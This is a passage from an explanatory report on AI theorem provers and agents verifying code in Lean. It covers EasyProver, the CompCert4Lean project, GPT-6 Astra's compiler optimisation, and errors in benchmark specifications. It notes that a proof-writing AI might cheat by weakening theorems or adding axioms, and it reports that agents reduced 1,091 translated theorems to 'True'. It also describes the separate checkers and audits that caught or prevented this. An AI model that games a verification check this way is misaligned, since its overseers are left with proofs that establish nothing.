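By October 2026, machines were much better at this. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which uses an ordinary commercial language model without further training. The model splits a proof into smaller parts and gives them to other copies of itself, using more than 300 copies for the hardest proofs. The table compares its results with some earlier results. CLEVER is another set of small programming tasks in Lean, and NTP4VC consists of statements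 that engineers needed to prove in existing verification projects.

| Benchmark | Earlier result | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 4.9% proved | All 189 tasks proved or refuted |
| CLEVER | 54.0% proved | 113 of the 143 tasks it could run, proved or refuted |
| NTP4VC | At most 3% proved | 588 of 600 statements proved and 9 refuted |
| AEGIS | None | 52.7% of 2,000 statements proved |

A refutation proves that the statement is false, which for a program and its specification means that at least one of them contains a mistake. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier figures count only proofs and are based on different numbers of attempts.

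Ganguly and colleagues created AEGIS because the other benchmarks had become too easy. A language model wrote Rust programs for competition problems, and a tool translated them into Lean. Many of these programs use fixed-size numbers, so the prover has to rule out the sort of overflow that let 130 and 134 pass the eight-bit check. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each statement and could neither prove nor refute 943 of them. Its success rate was 66.7% on easy problems and 37.6% on hard ones.

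An AI that writes its own proofs might cheat by weakening the theorem or adding a convenient axiom. EasyProver therefore fixes the theorem's statement in advance and again divides suggester from verifier, with a separate program checking the finished proof and the axioms it uses.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project, in which one expert, directing many AI agents at once, translated the core of the verified compiler CompCert into Lean from Rocq, an older proof language. The agents completed all 4,908 outstanding proofs. The original files contained about 149,000 lines, and the work took about six weeks, whereas the first verified version of CompCert had 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. The expert intervened 1,071 times, mostly to organise the work, and gave technical direction only three times.

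The agents had the original definitions and proofs to work from, so this was easier than verifying a new compiler. It still shows that people no longer have to guide the details of every large proof. The expert mainly decided what the agents should work on and in what order.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used proofs and tests together. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 24 hours to change the Lean version of the compiler to make compiled programs run faster. The final version had to keep the theorem that a compiled program behaves as its source code requires, and timed runs measured the programs' speed. On 29 test programs, running time was 11.7% lower than with the original CompCert. A similar attempt on the Rocq version achieved a 2.3% reduction, but one trial of each isn't enough to explain the difference.

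A self-modifying agent could divide the work in the same way. But GPT-6 Astra was changing a compiler, not itself, and people had already defined exactly what a correct compiler does. The DGM would need a comparable definition of a better programming agent, or at least of what a change to the agent must not damage.

### Mistakes in specifications

The compiler project also shows that a valid proof can establish nothing about the program it is meant to verify. After the agents first translated CompCert's theorems, an audit found that they had reduced 1,091 of them to the statement "True", which Lean accepts a proof of whatever the compiler does. Wang and colleagues caught these errors by having other agents compare each statement with the original before the main work on the proofs began. They also ran both compilers on more than 18,000 programs, and the two produced identical intermediate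 code. They needed such tests because no theorem establishes that all the translated definitions match the originals.

Human-written specifications have similar problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI coding agents to examine the 161 tasks in the CLEVER benchmark. They found errors in 80 of the benchmark's own specifications, and its creators accepted all of these findings.

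In 48 of the 80, people had expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a correct specification might require that *if* a list isn't empty, the program returns its largest number. The faulty version requires that the list isn't empty *and* the program returns its largest number, which no program can satisfy when given an empty list.

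Other errors made the specification too weak, and proof attempts often fail to reveal those. In 34 cases, an agent wrote a program and proved that it met a faulty specification. Proof attempts revealed only about half of the faulty specifications. Comparing each one with a second specification, which an agent had written from the same description, revealed most of them.

When the specifications were sound, the best agent wrote a program and proved it correct for 72 of 78 tasks (92.3%). When the agents also wrote the specifications, the best agent succeeded on 96.2% of the tasks that were possible. This figure is less certain because it relies largely on the agents' own judgement that their specifications were valid. CLEVER's stricter standard also requires a proof that the agent's specification is equivalent to the official one. At most 59 of the 161 tasks met that standard, compared with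 one in the original evaluation, which used older models and a ten-minute limit.

VERINA's specifications weren't perfect either, although at least two people had reviewed each task. Ganguly and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the company Harmonic settled 183 of the 189 tasks, proving 160 of the programs correct. The other 23 must have been refutations, meaning the program didn't meet its specification.

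Writing the specification has become the main bottleneck for small, self-contained functions. For harder code, such as the programs in AEGIS, finding the proof is also still a serious bottleneck.

Better provers won't solve the problem of specifications, because some task descriptions have more than one reasonable meaning. Sosso and colleagues found 13 tasks in CLEVER where the official specification was sound but the agents chose a different, equally defensible reading. They also asked one agent to write specifications for every reasonable reading of 105 tasks. It produced 290, and only 15 were equivalent to the official version. A person who reads "return the largest number in the list" may not have considered what should happen if the list is empty, but somebody has to decide that before there is a complete specification to prove the code against.
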